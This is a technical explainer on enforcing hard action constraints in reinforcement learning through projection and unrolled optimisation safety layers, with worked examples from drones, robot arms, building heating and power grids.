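# Unrolled optimisation layers that enforce hard action constraints in reinforcement learning

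## The control problem and what a hard constraint demands

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An unrolled optimisation layer is a stage at the end of such a controller that corrects its output before the machine acts on it. Engineers build the layer by taking an iterative optimisation method, fixing the number of steps, and writing each step as an operation of the controller's neural network. They use it when a limit must hold at every decision, not just on average.

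A drone flying among trees needs a limit of this kind. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes in a depth image and the drone's own motion and outputs a thrust and three attitude angles, 100 times a second. Their drone reached 7.5 metres per second outdoors, a speed at which it travels 7.5 centimetres between commands. In training, they rewarded progress and penalised closing on obstacles too fast. They regarded that reward as only a soft incentive, so they added a small program to correct each command in real flights. It takes the acceleration implied by the network's output and finds the nearest acceleration that satisfies an obstacle-avoidance condition.

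The *proposal* is the network's output before any correction, and the *executed action* is what the drone carries out. A *safety layer* is the computation that turns the proposal into the executed action. The forest drone's safety layer sits outside the network, whereas an unrolled layer makes a similar correction inside it, so the training procedure can pass gradients (the derivatives a network learns from) through the correction.

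### States, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At step t the system is in a state s_t, which for the drone includes its position and velocity. The controller applies an action a_t, the system returns a reward r_t, and it moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions from states, and here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected return,

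E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Nobody can write this function down for a real drone, so actor-critic methods learn it alongside the policy. The policy network is the actor and a second network, the critic, approximates Q. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, set out the two updates. For the critic, the algorithm takes recorded transitions from s to s′, computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and that target. For the actor, in the simplest case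 of a policy that outputs one definite action per state, it uses the chain rule:

change in θ ∝ average over states of (∂a/∂θ) × (∂Q/∂a).

The factor ∂Q/∂a gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate, and ∂a/∂θ converts that direction into changes to the network's parameters. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the same calculation as backpropagation through the combined critic and actor. The actor follows the slope of a learned estimate, so errors in that estimate also affect the actor. These errors are common, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists overestimated values among the known weaknesses of the basic scheme.

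A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second signal, the cost c_t, and a limit on it. The drone's cost might be 1 at every step it spends within 30 centimetres of a tree and 0 otherwise. Costs have their own discounted total, J_C(π), and value function, Q_c(s, a), which is the expected discounted future cost of taking action a in state s. A network that estimates Q_c is called a cost critic. Because cost is separate from reward, the designer can set a limit directly instead of deciding how many seconds of flight time a collision is worth.

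### What the limit applies to

The CMDP does not specify which quantity the limit restricts. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations.

The most popular is the episodic constraint, J_C(π) ≤ d, which sets a budget for the whole episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that it suits quantities such as wear or battery drain. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated test tasks, a typical budget is 25. Without discounting, this budget would let the drone spend a quarter of a second too close to a tree on every flight, or two and a half seconds on one flight in ten, because the expectation averages over flights as well as over time.

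An instantaneous constraint limits the expected cost at each step, requiring E[c_t | s_t] ≤ ε for every t. With ε = (1 − γ)d, it is stricter than the episodic budget d. If every step satisfies it, the expected discounted costs are bounded by a geometric series that sums to d, but a policy can meet the episodic budget and still far exceed the per-step limit at some steps. The constraint still only limits an expectation, so with ε = 0.01 and a flight of 1,000 steps, the drone could average ten violations per flight.

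Robot builders often want a different limit, a cap on the probability of any collision during a flight. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show that such limits are not equivalent to limits on cumulative cost. A cost budget can guarantee the probability limit, because the chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, but it may also rule out acceptable policies.

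A known limit on the action involves no averaging. Upper and lower bounds on a drone's acceleration along each axis, for example, give a formula that a program can check before the drone moves. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this an explicit constraint, as opposed to an implicit one, which has no accurate formula and which the system must learn from data. Obstacle avoidance can sometimes be an explicit constraint too. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) assumes circular obstacles at known positions and a simple model of horizontal motion. Under those assumptions, staying clear of an obstacle becomes a linear inequality on the acceleration, with coefficients that follow from the drone's current position and velocity.

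Here, a *hard constraint* is a limit that must hold at every decision. A *state-wise constraint* applies separately at every visited state, and researchers use the term in two ways. In one, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) requires the actual cost of every transition, not its expected cost, to stay below a fixed threshold. Its example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is standing on a stable surface.

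The other usage comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the drone's builders, in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. They require Q_c(s_t, a_t) ≤ δ at every visited state. They consider the cost of the next step alone too short-sighted, because some actions cause harm much later, when no single action may be able to undo it. In their experiments the cost is 0 or 1, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.1. A violation that is certain to occur k steps ahead adds 0.99^k to Q_c, which stays above 0.1 for k up to 229, so the constraint rules out actions that make a violation certain even that far ahead. But Q_c is an expected value, so an action with a one-in-ten chance of immediate collision and no later risk also has Q_c = 0.1 and passes, even though the constraint is checked at every state.

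### Why a total near zero is hard to learn from

Setting the episodic budget to zero enforces a hard constraint in principle, but it makes learning difficult. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this equivalence to apply standard algorithms to hard constraints.

An episode may last thousands of steps, and one bad action breaks the limit. The algorithm can detect from the total cost that something went wrong, but not which action to change. Violations also become rare as the policy improves, so most episodes contain no cost and the estimated gradient is largely noise. When Zhang and colleagues set d = 0 for three episodic methods and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart, the methods failed to improve the policy and still incurred costs.

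An agent can also reduce cost by avoiding the states where it could earn reward. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which the reward lies in a second state, where one action is safe and another risks a cost. The best policy goes there and acts safely. A policy still in training sometimes takes the risky action, and it can lower its cost either by choosing the safe action more often or by entering the state less often. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard CMDP method, only works to reduce cost whenever the limit is out of reach. In this example it never increases the probability of entering the second state, and a drone trained this way might similarly learn to stay on the ground.

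Allowing a small positive budget makes learning easier but permits some of the failures the designer wanted to exclude. Wagner and colleagues tried a budget of 15 and found that on the easier tasks the policies used it, becoming less safe without earning substantially more reward.

### Safe during training, or safe when finished

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have crashed many times during training. Zhao and colleagues divide the field by when the policy must satisfy the state-wise constraint. Some methods aim for a final policy that satisfies it and allow violations before then. Others require every intermediate policy to satisfy it too, which requires prior knowledge: equations of motion, an accurate simulator, or earlier data. These methods also explore less, which can lower reward.

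The weaker goal is reasonable when training takes place in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. Wagner and colleagues assume simulation or a similarly contained setting, and Zhang and colleagues also aim only at the finished policy. A safety layer can serve either goal, depending on where its constraint comes from. If an engineer supplies a correct formula, the layer can protect a random, untrained policy as well as a good one. If the layer relies on a cost critic that starts with no data, the critic generally has to learn from violations before it can help prevent them.

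### Penalise, hand over or correct

A *penalty method* trains on the reward minus a weighted measure of violation, such as r − wc. If the weight w is small, the policy may accept violations to gain reward, and if it is large, the policy may become too cautious to perform its task. A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the weight, now called the multiplier λ, during training with the update λ ← λ + η(J_C − d), where η is a step size and λ is kept from falling below zero. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. Theory supports this approach for ordinary CMDPs, though *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the supporting result can fail when the limit applies to the worst cost along a trajectory. With a zero budget, there is never any slack to bring λ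 down, because the true cost cannot drop below zero. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained heating controllers with d = 0 and a cap of 100 on λ, and the multiplier reached the cap. Zero cost was impossible in their case because an episode could begin with the house outside its comfort range.

*Recovery methods* use two policies. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a task policy is trained only to maximise reward, and a recovery policy steers the system back to safety. A critic estimates how likely the task policy's action is to lead to a violation, and the recovery policy takes over if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The task policy therefore doesn't have to balance reward against safety, but the method depends on the critic's estimate. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two policies can also work against each other and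 leave the system stuck near the edge of the safe region.

A safety layer leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it is *feasible*, meaning that it satisfies all the stated constraints, and otherwise *corrects* it. The classic correction is projection, which substitutes the nearest feasible action. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) used a projection layer to keep a simulated spaceship off the walls of a corridor. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead adjusts the action with a limited number of gradient steps that lower the cost critic's estimate. Neither method searches for the feasible action with the highest reward, and the nearest feasible action may earn much less than one slightly further away, so the policy still has to learn to propose good actions.

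### Two questions about any guarantee

The executed action may not satisfy the constraint as written, because a fixed number of optimisation steps may end before reaching the feasible set, and sometimes no feasible action exists. If the constraint contains a learned function such as Q_c, an action can also satisfy the constraint under the estimate but violate it under the true quantity.

A drone can satisfy its written constraints and still be unable to avoid a crash. Suppose it flies straight at a wall at 6 metres per second and can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If it is still flying at full speed 2 metres from the wall, its position and full braking are both allowed, but it will hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. Rahmadiansah also restricts how fast the drone may approach an obstacle, and proves that it stays clear provided that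 it starts within the restriction and that an admissible acceleration exists at every later moment. Acceleration limits can make that last condition fail.

Even a simple limit raises the problem. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a quadrotor tracks a vertical loop that would take it to 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres. The ceiling is a single inequality on altitude, but the controller has to respect it through the aircraft's full ten-dimensional dynamics. Markgraf and colleagues account for the future by defining an action as safe if, after it, some policy can keep satisfying the constraints at all later times. A layer that projects onto the set of safe actions would settle both questions, if someone can compute that set.

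## Projecting an action onto the allowed set inside a network

Finding the nearest feasible action means solving a small minimisation problem. If â is the proposal and F is the set of feasible actions, the executed action is

a* = the action a in F that minimises ½‖a − â‖².

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, and the factor ½ only tidies up the derivatives.

How hard the projection is depends on the shape of the allowed set F. If each component of the action only has its own upper and lower bounds, each can be limited to its range separately, which is called clipping. For example, if a drone's acceleration is limited to 5 metres per second squared along each axis, clipping changes a proposed action of (7, 2) to (5, 2). Projection is harder when the limits tie components together, because changing one component affects which values the others can take.

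### One linear constraint

The simplest such constraint is a single linear inequality, for which the projection has an exact formula. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, by Gal Dalal and colleagues, uses that formula as the last layer of a policy network. The constraint requires a measured quantity c(s), called the safety signal, to be no greater than a limit b after the next step. The signal could be the temperature in a data centre or a robot's closeness to a wall.

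They assumed that nobody had written down how actions change the signal, so they learned it from data with a model that is linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

A small neural network maps the state to a vector g(s), with one number for each component of the action. Each number measures how strongly that component raises the signal. The vector can depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any one state the constraint is a linear inequality on the action.

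To train the model, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and recorded the state, action and next state at every step. They then adjusted the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual signal. One hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to how well the safety layer worked. When they kept one random action for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the model fitted its data better but the safety layer corrected actions less well.

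The correction itself takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the proposal breaks the constraint. The nearest feasible action lies on the boundary, where c + g·a = b. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is the direction of g, so a* = â − λg for some positive number λ. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives

λ = (c + g·â − b) / (g·g).

The numerator is how far the model predicts the signal will exceed its limit. If the proposal is already feasible, the numerator is zero or negative, and the layer sets λ to zero.

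For example, suppose the current signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, g = (0.3, 0.4) and the proposed action is (2, 1). The predicted signal is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. Since g·g = 0.25, λ is 2 and the executed action is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.3, 0.4) = (1.4, 0.2). The predicted signal for that action is 1, equal to the limit.

With several constraints, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest one. This is correct if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it holds with equality and affects the answer. Dalal and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the closest. The method can fail in a corner, where two constraints are active. If neither component of the action may exceed 1 and the proposal is (2, 3), the values of λ are 1 and 2, so the layer returns (2, 1), which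 still breaks the first limit. The researchers suggested treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal, and in a rough trial on their easiest task this worked about as well.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, the agent fires the thrusters of a spaceship that has to reach a target without touching the walls. A test episode followed every training episode. With the layer, no test episode ended in a violation in any of the ten runs of each task. Without it, many did, even when a penalty was added near the boundary and six widths were tried for the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned a useful policy.

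These zero violation counts depend partly on a safety margin. The ball's region was 1 unit wide, and the layer began to correct the ball 0.1 units from the edge. The spaceship's margin was 0.05 units in a corridor 1 unit wide. Small model errors and some drift could therefore occur without counting as violations. The counts exclude the 1,000 random episodes used to train the model. Those episodes ended early whenever the object left its region.

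### Several constraints at once

A robot arm has dozens of limits, and several may be active together. Finding the nearest feasible action is then a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimise ½‖a − â‖² subject to Ga ≤ h,

where each row of the matrix G and the matching entry of h describe one inequality. There is no general one-line formula for the answer, so the layer has to run a solver. Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) placed a quadratic programme solver inside a neural network and supplied the gradients needed for training. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning on an industrial robot arm with six joints.

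In their system, an action is the change in each joint angle over the next step. A limit on joint speed gives rows of G and h that never change. The rows for a joint position limit depend on the current angle, because a joint 10 degrees from its stop can turn at most 10 degrees towards it. The rows for torque limits come from the arm's equations of motion. Collision limits apply only when part of the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle. The arm's approach speed is then capped, and the cap falls to zero at a minimum distance. If the arm is closer than that, it must move away. The system had 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

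OptLayer solves the programme with an interior-point method. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations to improve the action and the multipliers, one per constraint, which play the same role as λ above. In the paper's experiments, the method usually converged in about five iterations, but OptLayer always ran ten so that the network could process many states in parallel.

They compared three ways for the policy to learn when the robot executes a corrected action:

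- The policy treats the reward as if the proposal had earned it.
- The policy treats the reward as if it had chosen the corrected action itself.
- The policy makes two updates, one for the proposal, with a deduction for how far it broke the constraints, and one for the corrected action with the full reward.

In simulation, the arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. It never collided under any of the three methods, while an unconstrained policy learned to reach the target but kept colliding. The unconstrained policy needed 5,350 episodes to reach an average reward of 700, the first method 4,950 and the third 3,250. The second never reached that reward, and Pham and colleagues suspected that early corrections were too far from anything the policy would have proposed. The layer added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step, but the third method still finished in 5 hours 48 minutes,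 compared with 7 hours 53 minutes for the unconstrained policy.

When the policies were moved to a real arm, the unconstrained policy reached its target but knocked over a balloon on the way, while the policy trained with the third method went around it. In another test, the arm learned a simpler reaching task from scratch beside a cake and did not touch the cake in six hours of training. The constraints relied on a camera to locate the obstacle, so an error in the obstacle's measured position would have made the constraint wrong too.

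### Implicit differentiation

Gradients can pass through every operation in OptLayer, but Pham and colleagues left training through the layer to future work. Such training requires the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. One way to get it is to differentiate each step of the solver in turn. Another, *implicit differentiation*, uses only the solver's final answer, which satisfies equations that must still hold after a small change in the proposal.

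Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, set out the calculation for linear constraints. It starts from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the solution of a convex problem. Write G_i for row i of G and λ_i for its multiplier. The two conditions that matter here are

a* − â + Gᵀλ = 0,

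λ_i (G_i a* − h_i) = 0 for every i.

The first condition means that the correction is a combination of the directions perpendicular to the constraint boundaries. The second means that each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero. The action a* must also be feasible, and no multiplier may be negative.

Now let the proposal change by a small amount dâ, while G and h stay fixed. The solution changes by da and the multipliers by dλ. Differentiating the two conditions gives

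da − dâ + Gᵀdλ = 0,

(G_i a* − h_i) dλ_i + λ_i G_i da = 0 for every i.

The solver has already found a* and λ, so these are linear equations in da and dλ, and a computer can solve them directly. An inactive constraint has λ_i = 0 but G_i a* − h_i ≠ 0, so its dλ_i is zero and it drops out. An active constraint with a positive multiplier forces G_i da = 0, so the executed action can only move along that boundary. With one active constraint whose direction is g, the result is

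da = dâ − g (g·dâ) / (g·g).

In the earlier example, raising the first component of the proposal by 0.1 changes the executed action by (0.064, −0.048). Applying the correction formula to (2.1, 1) gives the same change. Moving the proposal directly away from the boundary does not change the executed action, so the policy receives no gradient in that direction.

Training needs only the product of the projection's Jacobian with ∂Q/∂a, the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Solving one linear system gives this product without storing the solver's steps. The derivative does not exist at a few points, where a constraint holds with equality but its multiplier is zero. There, a small change in the input makes the constraint active or inactive, depending on the direction of the change.

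The same approach works for other convex problems. Agrawal and colleagues released cvxpylayers, a software library that solves a convex problem and supplies the derivatives.

### Projection in energy control

Chen and colleagues used cvxpylayers to build PROF (short for "projected feasibility") and tested it on a simulated heating system for a 600-square-metre university space in Pittsburgh. The controller sets the temperature of the heating water every 15 minutes and must keep the room between 21.9 and 25.5 °C while people are in it.

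Rooms warm up slowly, so a temperature limit at 9 a.m. affects the settings for several hours before. The network therefore proposes 12 settings covering the next three hours. The layer projects this whole plan onto the set of plans that keep the room within its limits according to a linear model of the building. The controller executes the first setting and makes a new plan 15 minutes later. The linear model's typical error was 0.14 °C on data not used to fit it.

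PROF's network was pretrained to imitate a simple controller that turned up the heating only when the building became occupied, which left mornings too cold. With the projection layer attached, the system preheated the building from the start, although the network had never seen an example of preheating. The training loss also penalised the distance between the network's proposed action and its projection, because the projection alone cannot steer a proposal towards the inside of the feasible set.

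Over one winter of weather data, PROF used 4% less heating than the best earlier learning controller and 24% less than the building's existing controller. A version trained with the projection but without passing gradients through it used about 8% more heating than PROF. PROF's result varied by about 6% between its five runs, so its 4% advantage over the earlier controller is within that variation. The 8% difference is somewhat stronger evidence that the gradients helped, though the runs without them varied about as much as PROF's.

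In a second test, PROF controlled the power from 21 solar installations on a simulated electricity grid, once a second for a week. It had to waste as little solar power as possible while keeping voltages within limits. Grid voltages follow nonlinear equations, so PROF again used a linear approximation, this time with a known maximum error. The feasible set allowed for that error, so every action in it also met the real constraints. Voltages stayed within their limits at all 604,800 steps, even though the network started with random parameters. A standard rule that reacts to local voltage had a violation rate of 22%. After a day of learning, PROF wasted as little solar power as its cautious feasible set allowed.

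### Faster projection with Πnet

General-purpose solvers are slow for training, which may call the layer millions of times. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a layer that only computes projections. It uses Douglas–Rachford splitting, which projects onto a complicated set by alternating between two simpler ones.

For constraints of the form l ≤ Ca ≤ u, where a is the action, the layer introduces extra variables v = Ca and uses two simpler sets of pairs (a, v). The first set contains every pair that satisfies v = Ca and any other equality constraints, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. The second contains every pair in which v lies between l and u, and projecting onto it clips v to those bounds. Any pair in both sets gives a feasible action.

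The layer keeps a working point p and repeats three operations:

1. Project p onto the equality set to get z.
2. Compute 2z − p, pull its action part towards the proposal, and clip the result to get t.
3. Add ω(t − z) to p, where ω is a fixed number between 0 and 2.

As the rounds continue, z and t approach the same point, whose action part is the projection. The layer stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns the action part of z, so the returned action satisfies the equality constraints but may slightly violate an inequality constraint.

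For the gradient, Πnet uses the fact that at the exact solution another round changes nothing. If Φ stands for one round, then p = Φ(p, â). Differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂p) dp = (∂Φ/∂â) dâ.

An iterative method solves this linear system, and each of its steps takes about as much computation as one forward round. Because the layer only approximates p, the gradient is also approximate.

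Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet by training a network to output good solutions to constrained optimisation problems. For a batch of 1,024 problems with 100 variables each, cvxpylayers took 2.6 seconds. Πnet took 0.096 seconds on a CPU and 0.014 seconds on a GPU, and its solutions were equally good. Training took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers, compared with 28 seconds for Πnet on a CPU and 4 seconds on a GPU.

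They also compared it with three alternatives. JAXopt is a library whose solver runs on graphics processors and also uses implicit differentiation. DC3 is a learned method that repairs constraint violations with a few gradient steps. The third was a conventional solver suited to each problem. These are the median times in seconds:

| Method | 100 variables, convex: one problem | 100 variables, convex: 1,024 problems | 1,000 variables, non-convex objective: one problem | 1,000 variables, non-convex objective: 1,024 problems |
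|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | 0.0055 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |
| JAXopt | 0.0142 | 0.160 | 0.0578 | 19.4 |
| DC3 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Conventional solver | 0.0006 | 0.62 | 10.2 | 10,720 |

In tests of Πnet and DC3, a solution was acceptable if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the best value. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems. DC3 was faster, but on the large problems it violated the constraints by too much for practical use.

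The conventional solver was about nine times faster than Πnet on a single small convex problem. A deployed controller usually projects one action at a time, and many control problems are no larger than this one. Πnet's advantage is therefore greatest in training, where the layer handles large batches, and on large problems.

### The cost in reinforcement learning

Markgraf and colleagues measured how much differentiating through a projection slows training by comparing two placements of the projection. In the first, it is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm never differentiates it. In the second, it is the last layer of the policy, and cvxpylayers computes its derivatives. Over 10,000 training steps, the second placement took 3.6 times as long as the first for a point robot avoiding obstacles, 6 times as long for a pendulum, and about 12 times as long for a quadrotor and for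 a building with a battery and a heat pump.

The ratio grows with the complexity of the projection. For the point robot, the action only has to lie in a given set. In the other three tasks, every state the system could reach at the next step under bounded disturbances has to lie within a safe region, which requires many more variables and constraints. OptLayer's overhead is much smaller, at 4 milliseconds per step, but it was trained without differentiating through the layer. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers, including Πnet, to reduce the overhead.

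### What exact projection assumes

The layer needs a description of the feasible set, and if that description is wrong, the layer finds the nearest point in the wrong set. PROF's grid controller could guard against this because its model's error had a known bound.

Most of these methods also need the set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible actions contains only feasible actions. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to every proposal, but without convexity there may be several. A drone heading for the centre of a tree could turn left or right by the same amount, and a tiny change in the proposal would switch the direction of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues note that engineers commonly replace the true set with a simpler convex set inside it, which rules out some safe actions. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan paths for up to 15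 vehicles, but they left out collision avoidance between the vehicles because those constraints are not convex.

At least one feasible action must also exist. On some cold mornings, PROF could not bring the room up to 21.9 °C even with three hours of full heating, and the temperature fell outside its limits. Planning further ahead could have helped in principle. The formula for one linear constraint can hide this problem because it contains no limits on the action itself, so it may return a thrust that the engines cannot produce.

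Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible approach that did not need a linear model. They trained a network to predict the safety signal from the state and action, then used gradient descent to search for an action close to the proposal with little or no predicted violation. This turned unsafe actions into safe ones, but the search had to run at every decision, needed careful step sizes and penalty weights, and could settle on an action that was not the nearest safe one. They therefore chose the linear model and its exact formula.

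## Turning the steps of an optimiser into network layers

*Unrolling* can turn the gradient search that Dalal and colleagues abandoned into part of a network. Five steps of gradient descent are a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons, the same kinds of operation that make up a neural network. Each step becomes a block of the network, and the number of blocks, K, is the layer's *depth*.

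### Sparse coding in 2010

The idea goes back to Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. They wanted to describe small image patches as combinations of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. The best description minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A standard method called ISTA starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats

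Z ← h(WX + SZ).

Here X is the patch, Z is the list of coefficients, and W and S are matrices computed from the dictionary. The function h moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if it would cross. An ordinary network layer also multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each number, so three iterations of ISTA can be drawn as a three-layer network.

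Gregor and LeCun then replaced the matrices that the theory prescribes with trained ones. They trained W, S and the thresholds in h, shared by all the layers, to bring the output as close as possible to the best coefficients, which they had computed with a slower method. With a dictionary of 100 patterns, one trained step was as accurate as 18 steps of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. With 400 patterns, it was as accurate as 35 steps. The trained network can beat a general method because it only has to work on patches like those it was trained on. However, it is not guaranteed to approach the best answer if it runs for more steps than it was trained with.

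They also pointed out that gradients can pass through the unrolled steps to any network that supplies their input. A safety layer relies on this. Its steps can keep the solver's usual formulas, without learned parameters, while the gradients train the policy network in front of it. Such a layer does not get the roughly twenty-fold saving in steps, which came from training the matrices.

### How the gradient runs back

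Write one solver step as x_{k+1} = A(x_k, u), where x_k is the action after k steps and u is any other input to the step, such as the state. Let B_k be the derivative of the step with respect to x_k, and C_k its derivative with respect to u. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, give the resulting recursion:

dx_{k+1}/du = B_k (dx_k/du) + C_k.

Software such as PyTorch can do this calculation automatically. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) explains that the software records a program's operations as a graph and then applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. For an unrolled layer, the backward pass runs from block K to block 1 and then continues into the policy network. At each block, it multiplies the gradient by B_k and adds the contribution that arrives through C_k.

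### Two motors on one supply

Suppose an action sets the power of two motors that share a supply, so the two values may sum to at most 1. The policy outputs (1, 0.85), which exceeds the limit by 0.85. Exact projection subtracts half the excess from each value and returns (0.575, 0.425).

An unrolled layer can instead use gradient descent on half the squared violation, ½v², where v = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1). The derivative with respect to each motor's action is v. With a step size of 0.25, each step subtracts 0.25v from both actions, so their sum falls by 0.5v and the violation halves.

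| Depth K | Action | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.85) | 0.85 |
| 1 | (0.7875, 0.6375) | 0.425 |
| 2 | (0.6813, 0.5313) | 0.2125 |
| 3 | (0.6281, 0.4781) | 0.106 |
| 5 | (0.5883, 0.4383) | 0.027 |
| 10 | (0.5754, 0.4254) | 0.0008 |

After K steps the violation is 0.85 × 0.5^K. This is never zero, so no finite depth reaches the boundary.

A step size of 0.5 lands exactly on the boundary in one update, the same result as the formula for one linear constraint in Dalal and colleagues' layer. A step size of 0.6 overshoots to (0.49, 0.34), which is feasible but leaves 0.17 of the available power unused. The ideal step size depends on how steeply the violation changes with the action, so no single value is ideal when there are several constraints of different steepness or a learned cost critic whose slope varies. Designers then tend to choose small steps, which usually leave some violation.

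### Any feasible action, or the nearest one

In the motor example, the steps approach the exact projection because they move at right angles to the only boundary. With other constraints they may not, because they minimise only the violation, which is zero at every feasible action, however far that action is from the original one. Searching for any action with zero violation is called *feasibility seeking*.

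With a second limit, reducing the violations can lead to a different action from the nearest feasible one. Suppose the first motor also has its own maximum of 0.5, in addition to the shared limit of 1 on the sum, and the proposal is (1.5, 0.5). The nearest feasible action is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the second motor unchanged. Gradient descent on the sum of the two half squared violations, again with a step of 0.25, gives a different result. The proposal exceeds both limits by 1, and the shared limit pulls both motors down. After two steps the action is (0.8125, 0.1875), which satisfies the shared limit. After that, only the first motor changes, and the steps approach (0.5, 0.1875), where the second motor is unnecessarily reduced by 0.3125.

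Feasibility seeking is attractive because it takes little computation. It needs only the gradient of the violation, and it replaces a constrained problem with an unconstrained one. *FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) trained a network with a feasibility-seeking stage that ran about 113 times faster on batches of quadratic programmes than a network with an exact projection. The training loss includes the squared distance between the network's output and the corrected point, which encourages small corrections but does not require the smallest possible one.

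Engineers can also unroll a projection method. But the nearest feasible action to an infeasible proposal lies on the boundary, so even a very close approximation can be infeasible. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting the first block at the centre of the ellipsoid of allowed actions instead of at the proposal. Each step moves the action towards the proposal, with a penalty that rises steeply near the boundary to keep it inside. With suitable step sizes, every block's output is feasible and extra depth brings the action closer to the exact projection, whereas in the motor example extra depth brings the action closer to feasibility. The method requires a known ellipsoid with a known centre.

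### Compared with implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation obtains the gradient from the solution alone. In terms of the step A, the equation that Πnet solves for its gradient becomes

dx*/du = (I − B)⁻¹ C,

with B and C evaluated at x*.

This formula assumes that the solver has converged. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, prove bounds on the error that results when the solver stops early. Unrolling gives the exact derivative of the action that the layer returns, however many steps the solver takes. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, chose unrolling for this reason and found that about ten solver steps were enough for their filter. But implicit differentiation works with any existing solver because it doesn't use the solver's intermediate steps, whereas an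 unrolled solver has to be rewritten in operations that the software can differentiate.

Implicit differentiation needs less memory than unrolling, because the backward pass through an unrolled solver uses the intermediate result of every step, so memory grows in proportion to K. *Theseus* (2022), which introduces a software library for differentiable optimisation, reports that on a task of estimating an object's state from touch, memory rose linearly with the number of unrolled steps but stayed constant for implicit differentiation, at about 22 megabytes in the forward pass. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that this growth limits how many steps a designer can use, and that checkpointing can reduce it. Checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which takes more time. Memory is not a concern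 for a two-component action and five simple steps, but if every step evaluates a large cost critic, the layer must also store the critic's internal values for each step.

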